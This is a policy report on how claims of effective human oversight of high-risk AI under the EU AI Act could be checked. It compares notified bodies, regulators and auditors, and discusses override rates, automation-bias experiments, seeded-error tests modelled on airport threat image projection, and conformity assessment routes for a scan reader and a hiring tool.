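# Who can verify human oversight of AI: public regulators, notified bodies or private auditors

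## What does a claim of effective human oversight say, and who could check it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people to monitor an AI system in use, understand its output, and override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It is making effective human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, the strictest category short of a ban. The companies that sell these systems, and the hospitals, employers and authorities that use them, will need to be able to make an oversight claim, which is a statement that people can oversee the system effectively.

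Someone then has to check the claim, whether a public agency, a state-approved private certifier, or an auditor the company hires. Before comparing the three, it helps to know what they would be checking, because "effective" can mean several things.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system is high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when the system is a product regulated under product safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an outside body's assessment before sale. The second is when the system is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment. The oversight rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, after amendments in 2026 postponed both dates.

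### What the law requires

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work.

Article 14 is mainly about design. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must have a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

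- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

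These are all abilities rather than results. For example, the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but an overseer who is aware of it can still approve a wrong output at the end of a long shift.

The provider can secure the five abilities by building measures into the system where technically feasible, by identifying measures before sale for the deployer to carry out, or by doing both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that shows the system's confidence level, or specify that a second doctor at the hospital should reread a sample of scans. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

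A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for instance by matching their faces against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, so some of the most likely users may be exempt. The two-person minimum is the only number in Article 14, which does not specify how many of a system's errors the overseers must catch.

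Deployers are responsible for staffing human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. But they remain free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, so a hospital, rather than the software company, decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour.

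### A scan reader and a ranking tool

This report uses two systems as examples throughout. The first is a hospital's scan-reading system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to illustrate a general framework for oversight. The system analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the scan and the system's output and decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that can occur after a system goes into use. If the errors form a pattern, a hospital committee can limit the system to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it.

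Software of this kind is a medical device, one of the regulated products in the European Commission's draft guidelines. It counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessor's approval. In practice, that means roughly Class IIa (the second-lowest of the EU's four main risk classes for devices) and above, as a lawyer explained in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The oversight duty on such devices could still change. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes a new power for the Commission to limit the application of Article 14, among others, where product law already protects people at least as well.

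The second example is an employer's tool for ranking job applicants. It compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores or a shortlist, such as the top five. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples, classes such a tool as high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

Gaube and colleagues describe a similar system that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores applicants' answers from 0 to 100 per cent fit. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager sees warnings about sound quality and word errors and is free to ignore the score. But a manager with many applicants and little time may never notice that a score was unusable. Documenting the roles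 also revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

Any checker will find mistakes harder to detect in the hiring example than in the medical one. A missed bleed usually becomes apparent in the patient sooner or later, but a good applicant who never got an interview goes elsewhere, and the employer's files contain no sign that the ranking was wrong.

### Three claims in one

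When a provider or deployer calls its human oversight effective, it could mean any of these:

1. The design permits intervention. Overseers can see what they need to see, and the controls for overriding and stopping the system work.
2. The deployer has assigned competent people and given them the authority to use those controls.
3. Those people do catch the system's errors and correct them.

The provider can vouch for the design and the deployer for the staffing, but neither can show how well oversight works just by describing its own arrangements, because that depends on how design and staffing interact in daily work.

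Oversight can fail in performance even when design and staffing are both in order. Suppose the hospital's system has a working override button, and the radiologist is a specialist who has been trained on the system and can overrule it without permission. Late in the day, the system marks a scan as clear, as it has correctly done with most of the scans before. The radiologist glances at the image, agrees and moves on, but the patient has a bleed that both the system and the radiologist missed. An inspector who read the manual, checked the training certificates and watched a demonstration of the button would have found nothing wrong.

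There are good reasons to think this is not rare, although how often it happens is an empirical question. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which overseers failed to detect wrong outputs or intervene effectively, and others in which the human check introduced new errors and biases. They break the task into steps that can each fail separately. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible in the time available. People are poor at passive monitoring over long periods, and explanations of the system's output do not guarantee that anyone understands it. Productivity targets can also reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, which works against their training.

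*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. Where the AI outperformed the people, combining them lowered performance. This is limited evidence about oversight, because a radiologist using an AI scan reader could do better than the radiologist alone and catch some of the AI's errors, yet still do worse than the AI alone. But it does undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it safer.

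Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for the habit of offering a "human in the loop" as reassurance without evidence that the human has any effect. They also point to a legal incentive for it. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal human reviewer may be enough to avoid them. The European Commission seems to expect the problem too. One of its employment examples is a hypothetical ride-hailing platform where human oversight exists formally, but in practice the algorithm alone sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything.

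The law's wording leaves room for argument about whether it requires oversight to work in practice or only requires suitable design and staffing. Systems must be such that people *can* oversee them effectively, and a provider could reasonably reply that it can't control what a tired radiologist does in a hospital. But Article 14 says the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, and oversight that never catches an error doesn't achieve that aim. Gaube and colleagues accordingly measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This seems the better reading, at least of what the public would take the claim to mean. It leaves open how much reduction is enough, and the European Commission has left guidance on complying with the requirements until later.

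### Approving every decision, or watching and stepping in

"Overseer" can describe two different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates them by what happens if the person does nothing. In the first job, no decision comes out, because the process needs the person's approval every time. In the second, the system carries on by default, and the person monitors it and may intervene. The human's role therefore differs in kind between a computer that acts once a human approves and one that acts unless a human vetoes within a minute, even though the two arrangements look similar.

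A radiologist who has to sign every report is a gate, while the clinical safety officer who watches error trends is a switch. A recruiter using the ranking tool is a gate if the employer requires them to confirm each rejection, and a switch if the employer lets the tool reject everyone below a certain score unless the recruiter steps in.

Baum and Laux argue that clicking "approve" on everything is not oversight, and that proper oversight is always a switch role, with real preparation and a real capacity to intervene. Their point about rubber-stamping is convincing. Their definition fits the AI Act less well, though they say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. The Act's article on human oversight includes a two-person rule for biometric identification, which creates a gate, so a checker working under the Act will meet both roles. An approver can fail by signing everything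 and still leave a complete record of human involvement. A monitor who never intervenes leaves an empty record, but so would a monitor watching a system that makes no mistakes.

Often the same person uses an AI system and oversees it. A radiologist, for example, uses a scan reader to reach a diagnosis and is also supposed to notice when it is going wrong. Baum and Laux think this reduces the overseer's critical distance and makes automation bias more likely. As partial remedies, they suggest either having a separate person higher up review patterns across many cases or adding a display that shows where the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

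### Who could do the checking

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. Some providers may carry out the assessment themselves, which is known as internal control. Others need a notified body, which is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated for the purpose. The Act's detailed rules set which procedure applies to which systems. In principle, five parties could check a claim of effective human oversight.

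| Checker | When it checks | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | Before sale | Nobody outside the firm |
| A notified body | Mainly before sale | The national authority that designated it |
| A public agency that approves products | Before sale | The government and the courts |
| A market surveillance authority, the public agency that investigates products already on the market | After sale | The government and the courts |
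| A third-party auditor under contract | When the client orders an audit | Its reputation, and an accreditation body if it has sought accreditation |

In the Osborne Clarke copy of the Act, the definition of conformity assessment covers only the requirements in the section that includes Article 14. The deployer's duty to assign competent people, in Article 26, is in the next section. A provider or notified body can therefore complete a conformity assessment without finding out who oversees the system in any hospital.

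Most notified bodies are private, so the Act has public authorities supervise them. The European Commission's *Article 28* requires every member state to have at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them. The state may delegate the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which normally works to establish formally whether laboratories, inspectors and certifiers are competent and impartial. The officials who decide on a designation must not be the ones who did the assessment. A notifying authority may not carry out conformity assessments or sell consultancy.

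So a patient who trusts the scan reader's certificate is trusting a notified body and the authority that once examined that body's staff and procedures. Designation is evidence that the body can check oversight well, but not that it did so for this scan reader.

### Six tests of a credible checker

A checker's verdict on an oversight claim deserves belief to the extent that the checker passes six tests.

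Whoever checks human oversight must be competent to do so. *Article 31* of the EU AI Act, which sets the conditions for notified bodies, requires permanent access to technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI system and the Act's requirements. That may not be enough for checking oversight, because someone also has to understand how people behave when they supervise machines and what a normal day looks like in a radiology department or a recruitment office.

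A checker also needs access to the workplace, to see how oversight is performed. The checker can judge the design from the provider's documents and a demonstration, but has to find out at the hospital whether the radiologist has forty seconds or four minutes for each scan.

Independence means having no stake in the outcome of the assessment. Article 31 is fairly strict about this. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its assessors may not help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The article has no rule on who pays the notified body's fee.

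A checker also needs a reason to report bad news, and independence alone does not provide one. An auditor with no shares in a company may still want next year's contract, and an agency that approved a product may be reluctant to announce that it was wrong. Liability can give checkers a reason to report problems, and so can the chance that someone will repeat part of their work and compare results. Who hears the news also matters. The staff of notified bodies are bound by professional secrecy about what they learn, except in relation to the notifying authorities of the country where they work.

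Checkers also differ in their power to act on what they find. A market surveillance authority can order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it. A notified body can refuse a certificate. A hired auditor can write a report, but the client can ignore it.

The last test is capacity, meaning enough people, time and money to check every system that needs it, and to check again when the system or the workplace changes. Article 28 requires notifying authorities to have an "adequate number" of competent staff but lets member states decide the number.

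A high mark on one test does not make up for failing another. An excellent auditor who never enters the reading room can confirm that the override button works, but not how radiologists use it. An agency may have the power to withdraw the scan reader from every hospital in the country, but it can't use that power well if its staff have no time to read the file. Some of the tests also conflict. Auditors can get into a workplace most easily when the employer invites them, but the employer is then usually paying them too, which can compromise their independence.

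## What must a checker measure to know that oversight works?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), and criticised governments for requiring human oversight of algorithms well before there was good evidence that people could provide it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) summarise this criticism in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Research had not shown that people and AI together reliably make better decisions than either alone, and the usual remedies, such as training the overseer or displaying confidence scores, helped inconsistently. An oversight rule might therefore do little except make a flawed system look acceptable. Green wanted evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

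The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises the EU institutions' own handling of personal data, warned that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. The AI Act still requires human oversight, so providers and deployers will have to produce the evidence Green asked for, one system at a time. A checker will need to know what good evidence looks like.

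### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of methods with a checklist at one end and an experiment at the other. They give three sample checklist items, all close to the wording of Article 14:

- someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI outputs;
- the overseer has received adequate training to understand what the system can and cannot do;
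- there is a stop button.

An auditor could confirm that the tired radiologist who glanced at a scan and missed the bleed had a warning about overtrust, adequate training and a stop button. The effect of a warning can wear off, and the Act requires providers only to *enable* awareness of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A training certificate shows attendance, and "adequate" could mean almost anything. The button shows that someone could stop the system, but not that anyone would know when to.

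A longer list would not solve this. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that one could keep adding items forever, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. They also worry that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a firm can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible.

A checker can test oversight directly by having the overseers monitor the system for a set period and recording whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. A variant compares two designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's output, to see which helps overseers more. These tests measure what the public cares about, but they are expensive and need people who know how to run studies with human subjects. The results can also mislead. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, and it goes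 out of date when the software or the staff change. A single study's result may also be a fluke.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with experiments, perhaps by starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. But the checklist would give a clear, wrong result for the tired radiologist. It would make more sense to decide whether an experiment is necessary by how much harm a missed error could do.

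### What current guidance looks for

Most guidance so far is closer to the checklist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into concrete verification steps. It labels each step either a control, meaning a process or safeguard that should be in place, or a test, meaning an empirical evaluation of how something behaves. All seven steps it lists under human oversight are controls. For four of them, the checker confirms that an operator can take over manually, assesses whether operators are able to supervise and intervene, and checks that documented governance arrangements and tamper-evident logs exist. The other three concern users' consent, preferences and ability to switch AI functions off.

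Their list for technical robustness is quite different and includes stress tests, simulated attacks and deliberately injected faults to see whether the system recovers. A checker who followed the mapping exactly would inject faults to test how the software copes, but not how the radiologist responds. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the mapping as exhaustive, so a checker could add a test of the radiologist.

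*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions on Article 14 for recruitment tools: whether overseers can correct a CV that the system has misread or adjust a ranking, how their training prepares them to interpret outputs, and whether the interface reduces over-reliance, for instance by showing several alternatives instead of a single prediction. These questions are better than yes-or-no items because a vague answer is easier to spot. But a provider could answer all of them well without knowing how many bad rankings its customers' recruiters notice.

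In its non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose. The deployer uses it before launch, and later in training, to see whether staff notice the errors. One of the agency's examples is a smart insulin pump that proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor is supposed to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. AESIA also wants the system to log its proposal and the human's final decision.

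The official guidance therefore includes an empirical test of oversight. But the guide ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can keep as evidence of compliance, and the only one about forced errors is a manual describing the function. None is a record of how the overseers performed, so a checker who asked for the whole file would learn that the hospital could test its doctors, but not whether they passed.

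A European standard could settle what evidence providers have to produce. The draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still under development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. It matters more than ordinary guidance because a system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement the standard covers. Langer, Lazar and Baum also mention a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, and expect Article 14 to inform such work. Checkers will be able to repeat a provider's measurement if the final texts require a detection rate on a stated set of errors, but not if they require only a description of the oversight measures.

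### Why the override rate is not enough

Once a system logs its own proposals alongside the human decisions, the easiest number to calculate is the override rate, the share of outputs that people change. It is tempting to read a low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, or as a sign that the system is good. The number alone supports neither reading. Suppose three hospitals each process 2,000 outputs a month, and in each one the radiologists override 24 outputs, all of them really wrong:

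| Wrong outputs | Overrides | Share of wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 100% |
| 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 240 | 24 | 10% |

All three hospitals have an override rate of 1.2%, but the first has perfect oversight of a very accurate system and the third has almost no oversight of an inaccurate one. To tell them apart, a checker has to know how many outputs were wrong, including the ones nobody noticed.

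Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer's task as signal detection, an approach psychologists use for any task where a person has to pick out something that matters from a background that doesn't. Here the signal is a wrong output. An overseer can catch a wrong output or miss it, and can accept a right output or raise a false alarm by overriding it. Two rates summarise this. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides. If a share *e* of all outputs is wrong, then:

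override rate = *e* × H + (1 − *e*) × F

Many combinations of *e*, H and F give the same override rate, which is why the log alone can't settle the question.

A checker needs the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, since an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error. Together, the two rates show whether an overseer can distinguish right outputs from wrong ones or is merely quick to object. The standard measure of this ability is d′ ("d-prime"), calculated as z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A radiologist who catches 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of right ones has a d′ of about 1.9. A colleague with the same d′ who intervenes more readily might catch 85% of wrong outputs and override 20% of right ones. In a month with 2,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong, the first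 would miss 16 errors and raise 98 false alarms, while the second would miss 6 and raise 392. Which is preferable depends on how bad a missed bleed is compared with an unnecessary second look, which these statistics don't measure.

Detecting errors is only one possible goal of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness, and each would need its own measurement. The first is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. A checker would want to know how long people take to do this and how long they have. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, which called for the then-proposed AI Act to include tests of human oversight, cited the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, after nearly 20 minutes in autonomous mode. The second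 form is error detection. The third is synergy, where people correct the system's mistakes and leave its good outputs alone, up to the point where the pair does better than either would separately. To measure that, a checker would also have to find out how well the person and the system each do alone.

A detection rate shows how often oversight fails, but not why. For that, the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose are useful. In their account, an overseer is effective if they have all of these:

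- *causal power*, meaning that they can really change the system or its effects (a broken stop button gives them none, and nor does an office where colleagues ignore their objections);
- *epistemic access*, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
- *self-control*, meaning that they can choose a course of action and follow it through, which may be impossible if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander;
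- *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight requires someone who is morally responsible and also has the right intentions. A checker can use the list without accepting this argument. Suppose an employer's recruiters pass on 90% of bad rankings. If they couldn't tell that the rankings were bad, the employer needs a better display or better training. If they could tell but had a target of 200 applications a day, more training won't help. But checking the conditions is a poor substitute for measuring results, because intentions and attention are harder to observe than missed errors.

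### How often people catch AI errors

The experiments so far give very different answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the starkest, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of the errors after wrong suggestions may have been other mistakes, not agreement with the suggestion.

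These figures don't translate directly into a hospital's detection rate. The AI was simulated, and after the first ten cases it was wrong in nearly a third, a higher error rate than any hospital would tolerate for long. The direction of the bias is hard to know because radiologists in the study had more chances to become suspicious than they would at work, but the researchers had also tried to win their trust first.

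The numbers are far lower in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Sterz and colleagues also mention cases where operators did identify automated systems' errors. Because the results differ so much, neither a provider nor a critic can cite a published experiment to show whether the staff of the provider's customers will catch errors.

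The way a checking task is set up can affect people's performance a good deal. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for carbon dioxide emissions figures in tables from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether participants who flagged an error also had to correct it, whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, and whether good performance earned a bonus. Having to correct errors made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. People's attitude to AI predicted their performance better than their demographic characteristics did, and sceptics caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts.

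An employer that makes recruiters justify every override in writing will have excellent records for an auditor, but the extra work may well lead to fewer overrides. Recruiters could also check the AI's output less when checking takes more work. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently, and explanations of the output don't consistently help.

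In hiring, the error is often a pattern across many decisions rather than a single wrong output. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated AI models, some of which preferred applicants of a particular race. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, the University of Washington (2025) reported. With a biased AI, they followed its preferences up to 90% of the time, according to a summary of the study in *BiasLab* (2026).

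The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the experiment closest to the AI Act's concerns. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a sums test and a trust game, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to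 discriminate.

The warning made no difference. Professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

But the professionals did often override the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. An auditor looking only at the override rate would have seen staff disagree with the AI almost half the time and might have concluded that oversight was working, even though the overrides weren't aimed at the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override and said they rarely learned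 whether their decisions had turned out well.

### How many errors does a checker need?

Since published results don't transfer well, a checker has to measure detection where people use the system. This is slow because errors are rare. The second hospital in the table has 2,000 outputs a month, 2% of them wrong, which gives 40 errors. The radiologists catch 24 of them, a detection rate of 60%.

With only 40 errors, chance has a large effect on that figure. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the detection rate and *n* the number of errors. Here it comes to about 15 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 45%, where the radiologists miss more errors than they catch, to 75%. To narrow the margin to 5 points, the checker needs about 370 errors, or a little over nine months of the hospital's work. By then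 the provider may have updated the software, in which case the measurement would be of an older version.

The formula treats every error as an independent trial, so it understates the uncertainty if two radiologists account for most of the misses. It also assumes that the checker knows about all 40 errors, but the log contains only the 24 that the radiologists caught. Assuming no false alarms, the other 16 are among the 1,976 outputs that everyone accepted. An independent expert who reread 200 of these would expect to find one or two.

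Seeded errors solve both problems, because the checker knows which outputs are wrong without having to search for them and can insert as many as the measurement needs. Ten radiologists who each worked through a test set containing 37 seeded errors would supply the 370 in days instead of months. The set would also need plenty of correct outputs to measure false alarms.

### Fictional weapons at the airport

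Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for more than two decades. X-ray machines add images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, and record whether the screener reacts. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the software as the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing it. If a screener missed a fake threat, the conveyor belt stopped and a message appeared on the screen. The US Transportation Security Administration later used the method daily to evaluate individual officers and shape their training, according to its page on *Threat Image Projection*.

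In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how far the resulting scores can be trusted. They used four years of data from one European airport, where the machines showed 728 screeners 1.2 million fictional threats, adding one to 2.9% of bags. Whenever a screener pressed the button for a suspected item, the machine immediately showed whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener had to look at the bag again without it.

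The team first asked how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Roughly 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was noise. That is good enough for comparing groups, but the recommended minimum is 0.8 if the result has consequences for someone's job, such as compulsory retraining. Reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts: a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r* has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Using 200 images would therefore raise it from 0.7 to about 0.82.

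They then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is the strongest reason to take seeded errors seriously as a measure of oversight, because it links performance on cases the software planted to performance on cases it did not.

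However, the scores on fictional items overstated how well screeners detect threats. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. Earlier research had found that screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. The average score also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognise the images. As scores bunched near the top, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 per person. An employer that tested its recruiters with the same ten flawed CVs every year would soon have the same problem.

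### Where seeded errors work less well

People are worse at finding errors when errors are rare, so planting more of them can change the detection rate. If the hospital added seeded errors at the airport's rate, it would have about 60 a month on top of the 40 real ones, and errors would go from 2% of outputs to nearly 5%. Radiologists would probably become more alert, so the test would overstate how well they did before it began. Airports use seeding partly to keep screeners alert, because real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting them. A hospital could seed errors permanently for the same reason. The seeding would then be part of the oversight, and the measured detection rate would describe the hospital's normal working conditions. A one-off test before an inspection would not measure those conditions, because the seeding would stop afterwards.

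Overseers who know they are being tested may also behave differently. The airport's screeners knew that the machines were monitoring them, but they didn't know which bag would contain a fictional gun, and they had a queue of passengers to deal with. A radiologist who reads a stack of test scans in a training room, with nothing else to do, has a much easier task. The result would show what the radiologist can do, but a checker would still have to find out how they perform at the end of a shift.

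A checker could test oversight during live work, but a planted error might then hurt someone. AESIA therefore wants the forced-error mode to work only in test environments. Airports can test live because the machine immediately reveals that the item is fictional, and the screener then checks the real bag. A hospital could try something similar by adding an old scan with a known bleed to the radiologist's worklist, under an invented patient's name and with a false "clear" from the AI. The software would have to intercept the report before it reached anyone's medical record. Even then, the radiologist would spend a few minutes on an invented patient while real ones waited. In recruitment, an invented applicant could take a real applicant's place on a shortlist.

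Seeding errors also requires knowing the right answer. This is usually possible with head scans, because later scans or surgery can confirm a bleed. Some hiring errors are just as clear, such as when the system misses a degree listed on the CV. But two experienced recruiters can disagree about whether the sixth-ranked applicant belonged in the top five, and in that case the checker has no clear error to seed. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all at once.

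For such decisions, a checker could borrow the design that Wilson, Sim and colleagues used. The checker would give recruiters equally qualified applicants, have the tool favour one group, and compare the recruiters' choices with those they make when the tool is neutral. This test doesn't require any individual choice to be wrong. If the final selections reflect the tool's preference, the recruiters haven't corrected it, however often they overrode its advice. The test needs many more decisions than one with clear errors, and someone still has to decide which applicants count as equally qualified.

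## Whom does the EU AI Act make responsible for the check?

Before a ranking tool goes on sale in the EU, only the company that made it has to check whether people can oversee it. A scan reader usually needs a notified body's approval as well. Article 43 of the AI Act sets out these routes. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote the paragraph on regulated products and left the other routes unchanged.

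| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions | A public authority, wherever the rules call for a notified body |
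| The other listed uses, including hiring, credit and education | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, usually a notified body |

Common specifications are technical requirements that the European Commission can adopt itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver suitable standards.

### The ranking tool

The Act lists eight areas of sensitive use. For every area except biometrics, the provider uses internal control. In the Osborne Clarke copy of the Act, this consists of three tasks:

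1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.
3. It verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

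The ranking tool's provider then signs a declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the declaration for ten years and give the authorities a copy if they ask. Nobody outside the company has to read the technical documentation before the tool goes on sale, and the provider doesn't have to observe recruiters using it.

The Commission can move any of the seven areas to all or part of the notified-body procedure without a new law, provided neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects. It must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

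A provider can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for an assessment that a person makes. No authority reviews this decision in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a gap because automation bias can lead people to follow a tool that was only supposed to support them. They suggest that providers should address automation bias before claiming the exemption. The 2026 amendments instead made the exemption easier to claim. Providers must still register the system and document their reasoning, but the registration no longer has to include a summary of the grounds. The Commission's examples class the ranking tool as high-risk, so its provider shouldn't be able to claim the exemption, but the provider is still the first to decide whether it applies.

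### The scan reader

For AI in regulated products, Article 43 uses the procedure in the product's own law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps these procedures across the product laws concerned. Manufacturers of ordinary medical devices of Class IIa and above can choose between procedures, but all of them involve a notified body. The scan reader therefore gets an outside assessment that covers human oversight. The product law's procedure also takes precedence when a regulated product is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. Emergency triage software is on that list, but if it needs a notified body as a medical device, it can't use internal control instead.

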